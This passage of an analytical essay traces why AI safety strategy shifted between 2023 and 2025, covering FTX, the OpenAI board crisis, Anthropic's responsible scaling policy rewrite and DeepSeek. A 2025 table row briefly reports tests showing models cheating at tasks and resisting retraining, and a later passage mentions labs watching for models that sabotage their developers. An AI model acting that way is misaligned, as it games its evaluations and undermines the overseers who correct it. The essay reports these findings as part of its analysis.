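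On 17 April 2023, five weeks after GPT-4 came out, Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He proposed that the government track advanced chips and require licenses for large clusters of them and for developing the most capable models. Developers would have to protect their models from theft, submit them to independent tests, and report serious incidents. He also proposed export controls on the models themselves, security features built into chips, a way to shut down large clusters quickly, clearer legal liability, public money for safety and security research, and an antitrust exemption for companies that cooperate on safety. The opinions were his own, not Open Philanthropy's, and he said that none of the ideas was original to him.

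He published because many people had asked him for policy ideas "in the wake of recent AI advances and discussion". Events had created the demand for these ideas, which came from other people's earlier work. A day later he added a sentence about why ambitious regulation was justified, citing a survey in which half of the responding experts saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome.

In a footnote, he attributed a change of mind to research. In April 2022 he had weakly favoured measures that boost the American industry, such as subsidies for chip factories. By April 2023 he had concluded from "recent analyses" that such measures were probably slightly harmful, partly because they might bring advanced AI sooner. He said more analysis could change his mind again. The footnote does not identify the analyses, and they came too late to affect the main decision, since Congress had passed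 the CHIPS Act, with about $39 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing, in August 2022.

By 2025, Open Philanthropy's leaders were writing with much more confidence. Berger and Oehlsen listed four changes since the early years and divided their grant-making into finding out what models can do, developing safeguards, and building up the field. Their examples of valuable policy work included California's SB 53, which requires safety disclosures from the largest developers. The table sorts the reasons from 2023 and 2025 using the definitions of shock, empirical study and desk research.

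| Date | What changed | Stated reason | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Muehlhauser published twelve policy ideas | AI advances led many people to ask for them | Shock |
| 2023 | He called ambitious regulation warranted | A survey of AI researchers | Empirical study |
| 2023 | He turned weakly against US subsidies | "Recent analyses" | Probably desk research |
| 2023 | He favoured starting global rules with US action | The chip controls, which Japan and the Netherlands followed | Shock |
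| 2025 | The field had changed since 2015 | Rapid AI progress and over $200 billion a year spent on data centres | Shock |
| 2025 | The field had changed since 2015 | Company heads and leading researchers acknowledged the risk | Shock, partly provoked by the field |
| 2025 | The field had changed since 2015 | Tests showed models cheating at tasks, resisting retraining and improving at virology | Empirical study |
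| 2025 | The field had changed since 2015 | Governments began to compete over AI and chips after ChatGPT | Shock |

Berger and Oehlsen mention desk research only briefly in the 2025 list, citing early modelling of how automated software engineering could speed up AI progress. This may understate its role, because people explaining a change of plan to outsiders tend to mention what outsiders have already heard of, and the essay was part of a series that later included an appeal to other donors for money. The policies themselves, such as companies' advance commitments about what they will do if a model shows a dangerous ability, originated in work by researchers whom Open Philanthropy and others had funded.

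### Was the field unprepared?

In a 2023 LessWrong post, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a user asked why nobody had drawn up plans years earlier for persuading the public and politicians. Muehlhauser's April post partly supports the complaint, because he wrote that, to his knowledge, none of the twelve ideas was detailed enough to implement immediately.

Some people had seen the change coming. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied that he had cut back his technical work in 2022 to spend more time on outreach. He gave two reasons, the first a forecast from a measured trend and the second anecdotal. He expected language models to pass a certain score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in 2023, and thought Google would then see them as a threat to its search engine. He had also been to a rich person's party before ChatGPT's release where well-connected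 guests were becoming anxious about AI. He held back a finished paper for months so that it would come out with GPT-4.

Others had expected public interest but not its speed. A researcher at an AI company wrote that he had long thought alignment would eventually go mainstream, and had chosen to advise decision-makers privately because he didn't think he could improve the public debate. He had assumed the community's requests would grow gradually as more people were convinced. If he had foreseen such a sudden change, he would have wanted some "huge asks" ready.

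One defender of the field rejected the premise. He pointed out that AI risk had become a respectable concern and the British government was spending millions on safety, all soon after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. He credited twenty years of groundwork. Another commenter thought that moving computer scientists from research to media plans would have been a poor use of a tiny community's time, especially as any plan would have needed replacing every couple of years. A third complained of hindsight bias, since the field could have prepared for many futures that never happened.

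The dispute over pessimism about governance is sharper because some people had warned against that pessimism at the time. The researcher at OpenAI argued that those who expected disaster had been far too pessimistic about governments before ChatGPT, and said that he and others had told them so. He also thought that experienced policy staff in Washington had been too slow to speak openly about AI takeover after ChatGPT came out. Someone who had been pessimistic from about 2018 to 2021 conceded that he had been wrong to expect no event alarming enough to change the politics. But he still objected that many people were seeking positions of influence without knowing what they would do with them, and he thought governments might yet do more harm than good.

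The belief that governments would never act on advanced AI could be tested before ChatGPT. CSET staff were working in the White House by 2021, and the chip controls of October 2022 showed that a government would accept large commercial costs over AI when it saw a threat to national security. The controls did not show that it would act on a risk of extinction, so a pessimist could reasonably have become only somewhat less pessimistic. The belief that nobody knew which policies would help was largely correct in 2020, by Muehlhauser's account, but it was a reason to do more policy research rather than to give up on policy.

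It is unclear how much harm the lack of preparation did. Biden signed his order more than seven months after GPT-4's release, and Britain had five months to prepare its summit, so officials had time to turn rough ideas into rules. A finished proposal might have made more difference in Congress. Senator Josh Hawley published principles for AI legislation in June 2023, and a bipartisan group of senators held nine forums on AI later that year, according to the Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy*. No comprehensive federal law followed. If someone had drafted a licensing bill in 2021, the senators would have had something to amend, though the bill would still have had to overcome the companies' lobbyists and pass a divided Congress.

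## 2022–2024: the FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A year later OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to reinstate him within five days. FTX's failure cost the field money and hurt the reputation of effective altruism, and the OpenAI crisis made company boards look weaker. Neither event gave people much reason to change their estimates of how dangerous advanced AI is or when it will arrive, so any change of strategy that followed needs an explanation other than new evidence about the risk.

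### What FTX had paid for

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he would give away most of his fortune on effective altruist principles. In February 2022 his foundation started the Future Fund, which supported projects meant to improve humanity's long-term future, and by September the fund had committed about $160 million. Part of the money went through more than a hundred outside "regrantors", who each received a budget to spend as they thought best. This let the fund make far more grants than its small staff could have assessed.

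*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a news summary from December 2022, repeats a *New York Times* report that FTX and its associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. That total greatly overstates what AI safety charities lost, because $500 million of it was an investment in Anthropic, which kept the money. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying FTX's customers and other creditors.

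That leaves about $30 million for everyone else. The Future Fund had also earmarked about $30 million for AI safety, a little under a fifth of its commitments. Its AI grants included $6 million for safety problems with large language models, $1.5 million for Cornell University and $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center. Some recipients had not yet been paid, while others feared that the bankruptcy court would take back money they had already received. The Alignment Research Center said it would return its grant, and Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations, later agreed to repay about $27 million.

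### Open Philanthropy's pause

Within days of FTX's collapse, Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. It expected the pause to last about a month, and in the meantime it honored existing commitments and still considered urgent requests. It reasoned that with the Future Fund gone, more projects would compete for its money, so it would have to fund a smaller share of them. It ended the pause in January 2023 and set a higher bar for funding, which many of its recent grants would not have met.

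FTX was only one cause of the higher bar. Much of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Meta, which had fallen sharply. Open Philanthropy's assets dropped by half, then recovered half of the loss. It said at the time that it would have had to raise its bar anyway, because of this drop and because the number of good applicants was growing. So FTX explains why the pause came that week better than it explains how high the bar went.

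Readers of the announcement disagreed about whether the funding bar should rise. One argued that the supply of talented people, project ideas and careful assessments hadn't changed, so each remaining dollar should now do more good than usual. He suggested asking the Future Fund's staff which of their grants they had been most enthusiastic about and starting with those. Another reader replied that FTX's support didn't prove that a project deserved to continue, and preferred to give people three months of funding to help them find other work. A funder could also reasonably keep spending at the 2022 rate despite the loss if the movement was likely to attract more billionaires.

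In a review of 2023, Open Philanthropy described a sizable funding gap left by FTX, but it had also more than doubled its staff in two years, to about 110, and nearly doubled its annual giving, to over $750 million. It planned to do more on global catastrophic risks. When a reader asked why it didn't spend much more on AI, an employee answered that the main limit was a shortage of qualified staff. The Future Fund's regrantors had been a way around that shortage, so losing them may have mattered as much for AI safety as losing the fund's money.

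Their loss also left the field more dependent on one funder's judgment. A critic who works on AI policy complained that Open Philanthropy avoided anyone who might say something controversial, and that it had discouraged people from explaining AI risk bluntly to policymakers. FTX can't fully explain this caution, because Open Philanthropy was already worrying about appearances when it made its early grant to MIRI. But applicants it turned down in 2021 could hope for another large donor by 2022, and after November of that year they had fewer funders to apply to.

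Rethink Priorities surveyed people in effective altruism in December 2022, after FTX collapsed, and found that their satisfaction with the community had fallen by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale. About 31% said they had lost substantial trust in its leaders or public figures. The survey probably missed some of the most disillusioned people, since those who answered still cared enough to do so.

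Damage to AI safety's influence is harder to find. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million from FTX companies in 2022, and six months after the bankruptcy it persuaded the heads of the leading AI companies to sign its statement on extinction risk. Governments also became much more receptive to AI safety concerns during those months. They might have been even more receptive without the scandal, but any such effect was small compared with that of ChatGPT.

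### Two prizes for changing a funder's mind

The collapse also ended an unusually direct test of whether desk research could change a funder's plans. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its beliefs about AI. It published its forecasts beforehand, giving a 20% chance that AGI would exist by 2043 and a 15% chance that, if AGI came by 2070, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of it. The largest prizes required a big change in these numbers, in either direction. The staff thought their focus on AI might be misguided or might not go far enough, and that finding out would redirect a great deal of money.

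Entries were due on 23 December. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and nobody won anything.

Open Philanthropy ran a successor contest in 2023 with $225,000 in total prizes, less than a sixth of the largest single prize in the original. According to *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), the aim was to "surface novel considerations that could influence our views" on AI timelines and risk. An essay could win without changing anyone's forecast, and the award page reports no change in Open Philanthropy's views. The prizes therefore rewarded useful arguments but didn't show how much those arguments had changed the funder's views, as a payout in the original contest would have.

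The six winning entries covered quite different ground:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow looked at interest rates. People who expect to be rich or dead soon have little reason to save, so if investors expected transformative AI, long-term rates should have been high, and they were not.
- Quintin Pope argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI to become suddenly much more capable and escape its training.
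- David Wheaton put the chance that a model would learn to fake good behaviour by default at less than 1%.
- Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk from how often comparable events had happened before, a method that tends to give low figures.
- Michael Cohen argued that AI trained only to imitate people is probably safe.
- Alex Bates replaced the single values in a model of AI risk with ranges and found that most combinations gave a low risk.

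Yudkowsky blamed Open Philanthropy's timeline reports for misdirecting the field. He also complained that the prize money had gone only to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk, and he was right, or very nearly right, about which arguments had won. Cohen is the least clear case among the winners, because he had warned elsewhere that advanced agents trained by trial and error could be extremely dangerous.

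The pattern doesn't prove that the judges wanted reassurance. Open Philanthropy was already spending heavily on AI risk, so it was more likely to learn something new from an essay that questioned the spending. Yudkowsky could answer that an essay arguing for near-certain disaster would also have challenged a funder whose best-known report put the risk at about 5%. Settling the question would require comparing the winners with losing entries of similar quality. The prizes were also a tiny part of the funder's spending. One general grant to GovAI in June 2025 was $2.8 million, about twelve times the total for the contest, and Open Philanthropy's AI budget showed no sign that the winning essays had reassured it.

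### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI had an unusual structure in which a non-profit board controlled the company that sold its products. The directors had a duty to put OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity ahead of its investors' interests, and they could dismiss the chief executive if they thought he endangered that mission. People who worried about AI had put some hope in this arrangement.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner of CSET; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in protest. Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive.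 On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed their letter and said he regretted his part. By Wednesday 22 November Altman was due to return, and D'Angelo was the only director who had voted to dismiss him and remained on the board.

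The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but the company was worth little without its staff. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and his removal put that deal at risk.

It is unclear how much the dispute was about safety. A law firm reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Desk research played a small part in the dispute, as Altman had complained to Toner that autumn about a CSET paper she had co-written, which compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's.

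In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that they had once thought OpenAI's structure might work, but had concluded that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They called on governments to regulate. The crisis triggered this real change in strategy, though Anderljung and colleagues had already recommended government oversight of the most capable models ten months earlier. The two directors also had a reason to blame the structure instead of their own handling of the dismissal, which they had explained badly to staff, investors and the public. Google, Microsoft and others had been racing since ChatGPT, so one commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* overstates the crisis's effect in saying that the "terribly executed attempt to oust Altman" helped to start an AI arms race.

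Some of OpenAI's safety staff also changed their plans, though months later and for several reasons. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its main alignment team, left in May, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike, who moved to Anthropic, said OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his researchers had struggled to get computing power. These complaints were about how OpenAI had long treated safety work. The failed dismissal of Altman may have convinced some people that nobody inside the company could correct the problem, but they did not give it as their main reason for leaving.

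### What experts thought of the companies

Distrust of the AI companies predated the board crisis. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked about the movement's mistakes, five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, and three thought the field was too close to them. Daniel Filan compared this to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Holly Elmore doubted that companies would voluntarily build AI safely and preferred to win over the public. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because releasing ChatGPT had drawn policymakers' attention to AI.

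The interviews can't show whether the crisis changed these opinions, because McLean does not date the individual answers. The sample also included nobody from MIRI, an organisation several respondents criticised. Still, neither FTX nor the failed dismissal is among the common complaints McLean lists, though both would have been relevant answers to the question about mistakes.

Respondents complained more about the field's way of thinking. Nine of the 17 thought it relied too heavily on abstract arguments like those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and three thought it had been wrong to dismiss policy and public opinion. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended the older theoretical work, saying that researchers then had no highly capable general models to experiment on. He thought the best work had since become empirical. If he is right, progress in AI changed which research was worth doing, regardless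 of what the research had found.

### Responsible scaling policies

In 2023 the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team also proposed a way to restrain companies in advance, the responsible scaling policy. The team had tested GPT-4 and became a separate organisation, METR, later that year. According to *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Practices*, such a policy specifies what level of AI ability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve.

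METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) presented these policies as a plan that people with opposite views of AI's danger could accept. Development would continue unless tests found dangerous abilities. METR acknowledged that the plan depended on the tests being accurate.

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited the evaluation team with originating the framework. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need the ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in when it knew more.

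Anthropic's responsible scaling policy preceded the OpenAI crisis by two months, so it can't have been a response to it. Its content came from argument and from early tests of models. In the months after GPT-4, companies also wanted to show governments that they took safety seriously, which may have helped the policy spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies besides Anthropic that had done so by 2026. Laws in California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice, now require large developers to publish a similar framework. Judged by adoption, responsible scaling policies are among the field's most successful products of research.

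The critic of Open Philanthropy's caution also doubted that evaluations and scaling policies would work. The critic thought Open Philanthropy's leaders had steered too many people towards them because the leaders trusted the companies too much, and predicted that this would look like a mistake within a few years.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a much looser one. The table compares the two, mostly as Williams and Freund describe them. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model.

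| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic would pause, unless an escape clause applied | No commitment to pause |
| Protecting model weights from hostile states | Anthropic's own commitment at higher capability levels | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Two levels beyond current abilities, partly undefined | Next level only |
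| Models that can do AI research | Special safety case once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | One higher threshold: two years of AI progress in one year |
| Public reporting | Reports on particular models and safeguards | Overall risk report every three to six months |
| Safety goals | Whatever would keep risk acceptably low | Published roadmap of ambitious but achievable goals, not binding |

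Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, it had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they did not. By 2025 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model as "currently not possible".

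Karnofsky (2026) gives a more personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and began pushing for the rewrite that February. He says Anthropic was correcting design flaws it had discovered by using the policy, not responding to a rise in risk or a sudden realisation that strong regulation was unlikely.

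He thinks one part of the old policy worked well. The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This took cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he believes they would not have managed it without a public goal. Anthropic put the safeguards into use in May 2025. The goals for the next level were too far out of reach to have the same effect. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope the deadline never came.

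The policy also made it harder for Anthropic to assess its own models honestly, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds might have meant stopping development for years. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

The timing partly supports Karnofsky's account. He started pushing for the change three months before Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards, so the ambiguous biology results that came afterwards can't have given him the idea, though they strengthened the case. The new administration took office in January 2025, a month before he began, so the dates don't rule out politics as a cause. He has an interest in defending a rewrite he led, but he also helped design the original and takes some of the blame for its faults.

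### Had Anthropic promised to pause?

Karnofsky says a large voluntary pause was never a core goal of scaling policies. He wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards, give regulators tested practices to copy, and build agreement about the risks. METR's original proposal had suggested an escape clause for a company whose competitors were racing ahead regardless. Karnofsky concedes that many people thought Anthropic had bound itself to stop, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

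The wording gave them good reason to think so. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the safety levels implicitly required a temporary pause in training if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, the first version's escape clause covered only an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic broadened it in the second. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said companies would delay development if necessary, and thought it would be strange if that had silently meant "unless others don't delay".

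*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. He asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. A reader who wanted to give him credit asked where he had said so in advance.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and that admitting this was better than retaining a promise it would break. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic largely evaluates itself. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and companies did pause some work that summer after incidents with AI agents. By July the policy had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), which keeps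 the main parts of version 3.0.

The OpenAI board and Anthropic's scaling policy were each supposed to stop a company when it had the most to lose by stopping, and they failed in related ways. The directors tried and lost, while Anthropic changed its rules before reaching that point. Toner and McCauley had drawn the general lesson in 2024, almost two years before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, so anyone who took their experience seriously had early reason to doubt that commitment.

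### The plan of 2024 in hindsight

*Have we already lost?* (April 2026), by a researcher who had worked on METR's original proposal, describes the field's plan in mid-2024 as having three steps. First, scaling policies and agreed red lines would buy time. Developers would then build AI good enough to make research two or three times faster, and keep it under control with methods that only had to work at that level of capability. Finally, people would use this AI labour to solve the remaining technical and political problems. The author thinks the last step received the least thought, and that many people hoped to improvise.

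The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that governments and companies might agree to conditions under which they would stop later. It led people to focus on Anthropic, evaluations, and methods for aligning or controlling existing systems. A commenter objected that this was the plan of one group, centred on the Berkeley research space Constellation, and that others had deliberately continued to pursue different plans. MIRI, for example, was already campaigning for a halt.

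The second part of *Have we already lost?* explains why its author was more pessimistic by 2026. Companies had written weaker policies than METR intended, and even Anthropic had loosened its own. AI was advancing fast enough that nearly full automation of coding by 2028 was a real possibility. The most ambitious technical research had not produced major results. This included attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, which had been the most popular research direction among McLean's respondents. The US government had become hostile to AI safety as such.

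Most of these reasons came from watching what companies, governments and AI systems did. The exception is the disappointing technical work, which is evidence about what research is feasible. None of the reasons is a new argument about strategy. However, the author is explaining why a plan looks worse, and such explanations naturally focus on outcomes.

The third part of *Have we already lost?*, written in April before the summer's agent incidents, gives reasons for hope. Anthropic had kept up with OpenAI despite having less computing power. Improvised alignment methods had kept working on more capable models than some people expected, and the author had seen no models deliberately sabotaging the laboratories that built them.

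The author also regretted that AI safety had concentrated so heavily in Anthropic. The author estimated that the company employed a plurality of the field's talent in 2024, after adjusting for skill, and a majority by 2026, partly because people had left OpenAI. The author thought the community no longer really existed independently of the company. Commenters called that an exaggeration, and one considered it false for governance, policy and public opinion but plausible for technical work. Many behaviours that worry researchers don't appear in small models, so people outside the large companies often can't study them first-hand.

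## 2025: DeepSeek and the change in US politics

The field's mid-2024 plan worked best if a few American companies led by enough to slow down when necessary, and if governments were willing to hold them to it. Both conditions looked less likely after January 20, 2025, when Donald Trump began his second term as US president and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The same day, DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known in the West, released a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public one. People in AI safety began rethinking their plans within days. Because the two events happened on the same day, it is easy to credit one with what the other caused.

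### What DeepSeek released and what it cost

DeepSeek published V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on it, on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, which takes more computing power but helps with mathematics and code. OpenAI had released an early version of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek let anyone download its models' weights. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts that DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT by 27 January, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%.

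Much of the alarm came from the reported cost of training V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put it at $5.576 million, assuming each Nvidia H800 chip rented for $2 an hour. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave the cost of the reasoning stage only later, in an expanded version.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
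| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental version | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Data for fine-tuning R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The V3 figure leaves out earlier research and test runs, as DeepSeek's report says. *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* points out that it also leaves out staff, data and infrastructure (Heim and Huang). In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, and guessed that the major American companies had two or three times as many (Amodei). People who said DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost its rivals billions were therefore comparing one training run with whole research budgets.

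The number is plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or piece of a word, which greatly reduces computation. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard scaling formulas to estimate that training took about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. V3 was therefore consistent with the earlier scaling laws. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* also found the reported efficiency feasible on H800 chips, but could not confirm that DeepSeek had used them.

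### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked them, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution. The training method then scored each answer relative to its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation.

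Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes text like the high-scoring answers more likely and text like the low-scoring ones less likely. DeepSeek's method needed less computation than an older one, which required a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer was going.

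During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 first on a few thousand readable examples, then with reinforcement learning, then on about 800,000 selected examples, and finally with more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75.7% for o1.

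DeepSeek also had some indirect help from its competitors. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say DeepSeek didn't deliberately add such text in the last stage of V3's main training.

### How surprising was it?

Amodei argued that V3's training cost was on trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of about four a year. V3 came out roughly a year after the American models it resembled, and he thought it was only as good as a model that cost about half as much to train. Together, these estimates implied that V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as the American models. His own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", so V3's $5.6 million was no lower than he would have expected.

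The conclusion depends on the assumed rate. In 2020, Amodei's team at OpenAI had published an estimate of 1.68 times a year, equivalent to the 16-month halving time that Cotra took from a study of image recognition. At that rate, V3 should have cost a quarter to a third as much as its American counterparts. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost less than a fifth as much, so anyone still relying on the 2020 figure had reason to be surprised. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had an interest in making its achievement look ordinary, but later measurements of algorithmic progress were also well above the 2020 rate.

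R1 surprised specialists less than the public. DeepSeek had published test results for a preview version in November, as Heim and Huang noted, and Alibaba had released an open reasoning model the same month. Amodei considered R1 much less interesting than V3 because it essentially repeated what OpenAI had done. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, was more impressed by R1-Zero and asked whether the large companies had already known that its method would work or Amodei was playing it down.

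The larger surprise was that the models came from China. An essay posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong in late January described an earlier common belief that the United States led China by about two years, and now put the lead at 3 to 12 months. Similarly, Amodei thought V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older.

### Had the export controls failed?

The export controls of October 2022 were supposed to keep Chinese companies from training models like these. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after R1, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to do more with fewer chips. Others questioned whether a country needs huge numbers of the best chips to compete, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI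 Race* called for rethinking the controls because the gap between the two countries was narrower than people had assumed.

Defenders of the controls replied that DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips it could buy legally. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules while performing about as well as the H100, which those rules banned from sale to China. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the Commerce Department noticed this loophole within a month but didn't close it until October 2023. Nvidia later confirmed that DeepSeek's H800s had arrived before the H800 was banned, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. If the department had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which RAND rates at less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance. V3 was therefore good evidence that the first version of the controls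 was flawed, but weak evidence about how well controls would work once that flaw was fixed.

Heim and Huang added that even good controls take time to work, because Chinese companies were still using data centres built before the restrictions and would feel the shortage only when they needed to expand or replace them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* also argued that controls take time, because a new generation of chips takes two or three years to develop and deliver. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, also denied that R1 had invalidated the controls, though he thought it had exposed real weaknesses in American AI policy.

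Amodei and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, disagreed about how much the controls had already affected the company. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American companies and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. Liang had said, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." He estimated that DeepSeek needed four times as much computing power for comparable results. He attributed a factor of two to less efficient training and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. If Liang was right, the controls were already holding DeepSeek back, but he also had a reason to complain about them in public.

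Little of this debate was new. Huawei had set off a similar one in 2023, when it launched a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip while the US commerce secretary was visiting China. The US government had closed the H800 loophole fifteen months before R1. Amodei had called for stronger export controls a few weeks before R1, and afterward he considered them even more important. In Collier's terms, R1 was a straw in the wind, because people on both sides could fit it into what they already believed.

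The claim that the controls needed more time was hard to test over the next two years because the US government kept changing them. In April 2025 it required a licence to sell H20 chips to China, a restriction that Amodei, Heim and Huang had all supported. That summer it agreed to allow the sales, and in December Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200. Early in 2026 Epoch estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. That is close to Amodei's estimate for V3, so China had neither caught up nor fallen far behind.

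### Computing power and open models

For AI safety, the more important question was whether limits on computing power could still help control who builds dangerous systems. Heim and Huang distinguished two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets a small company build what only the largest could before. The performance effect lets the largest companies build something better with the same chips. Heim had described both in a 2023 paper with Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown. On this view, limits on computing power can preserve a lead at the frontier, but they can't prevent others from gaining a given ability for long.

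DeepSeek's results illustrate the difficulty of using training compute to decide which models must be reported to regulators. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* estimates that training V3 took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold above which Biden's order had required American companies to report their training runs. An American company could have trained a model as capable as V3 without having to report it under that rule.

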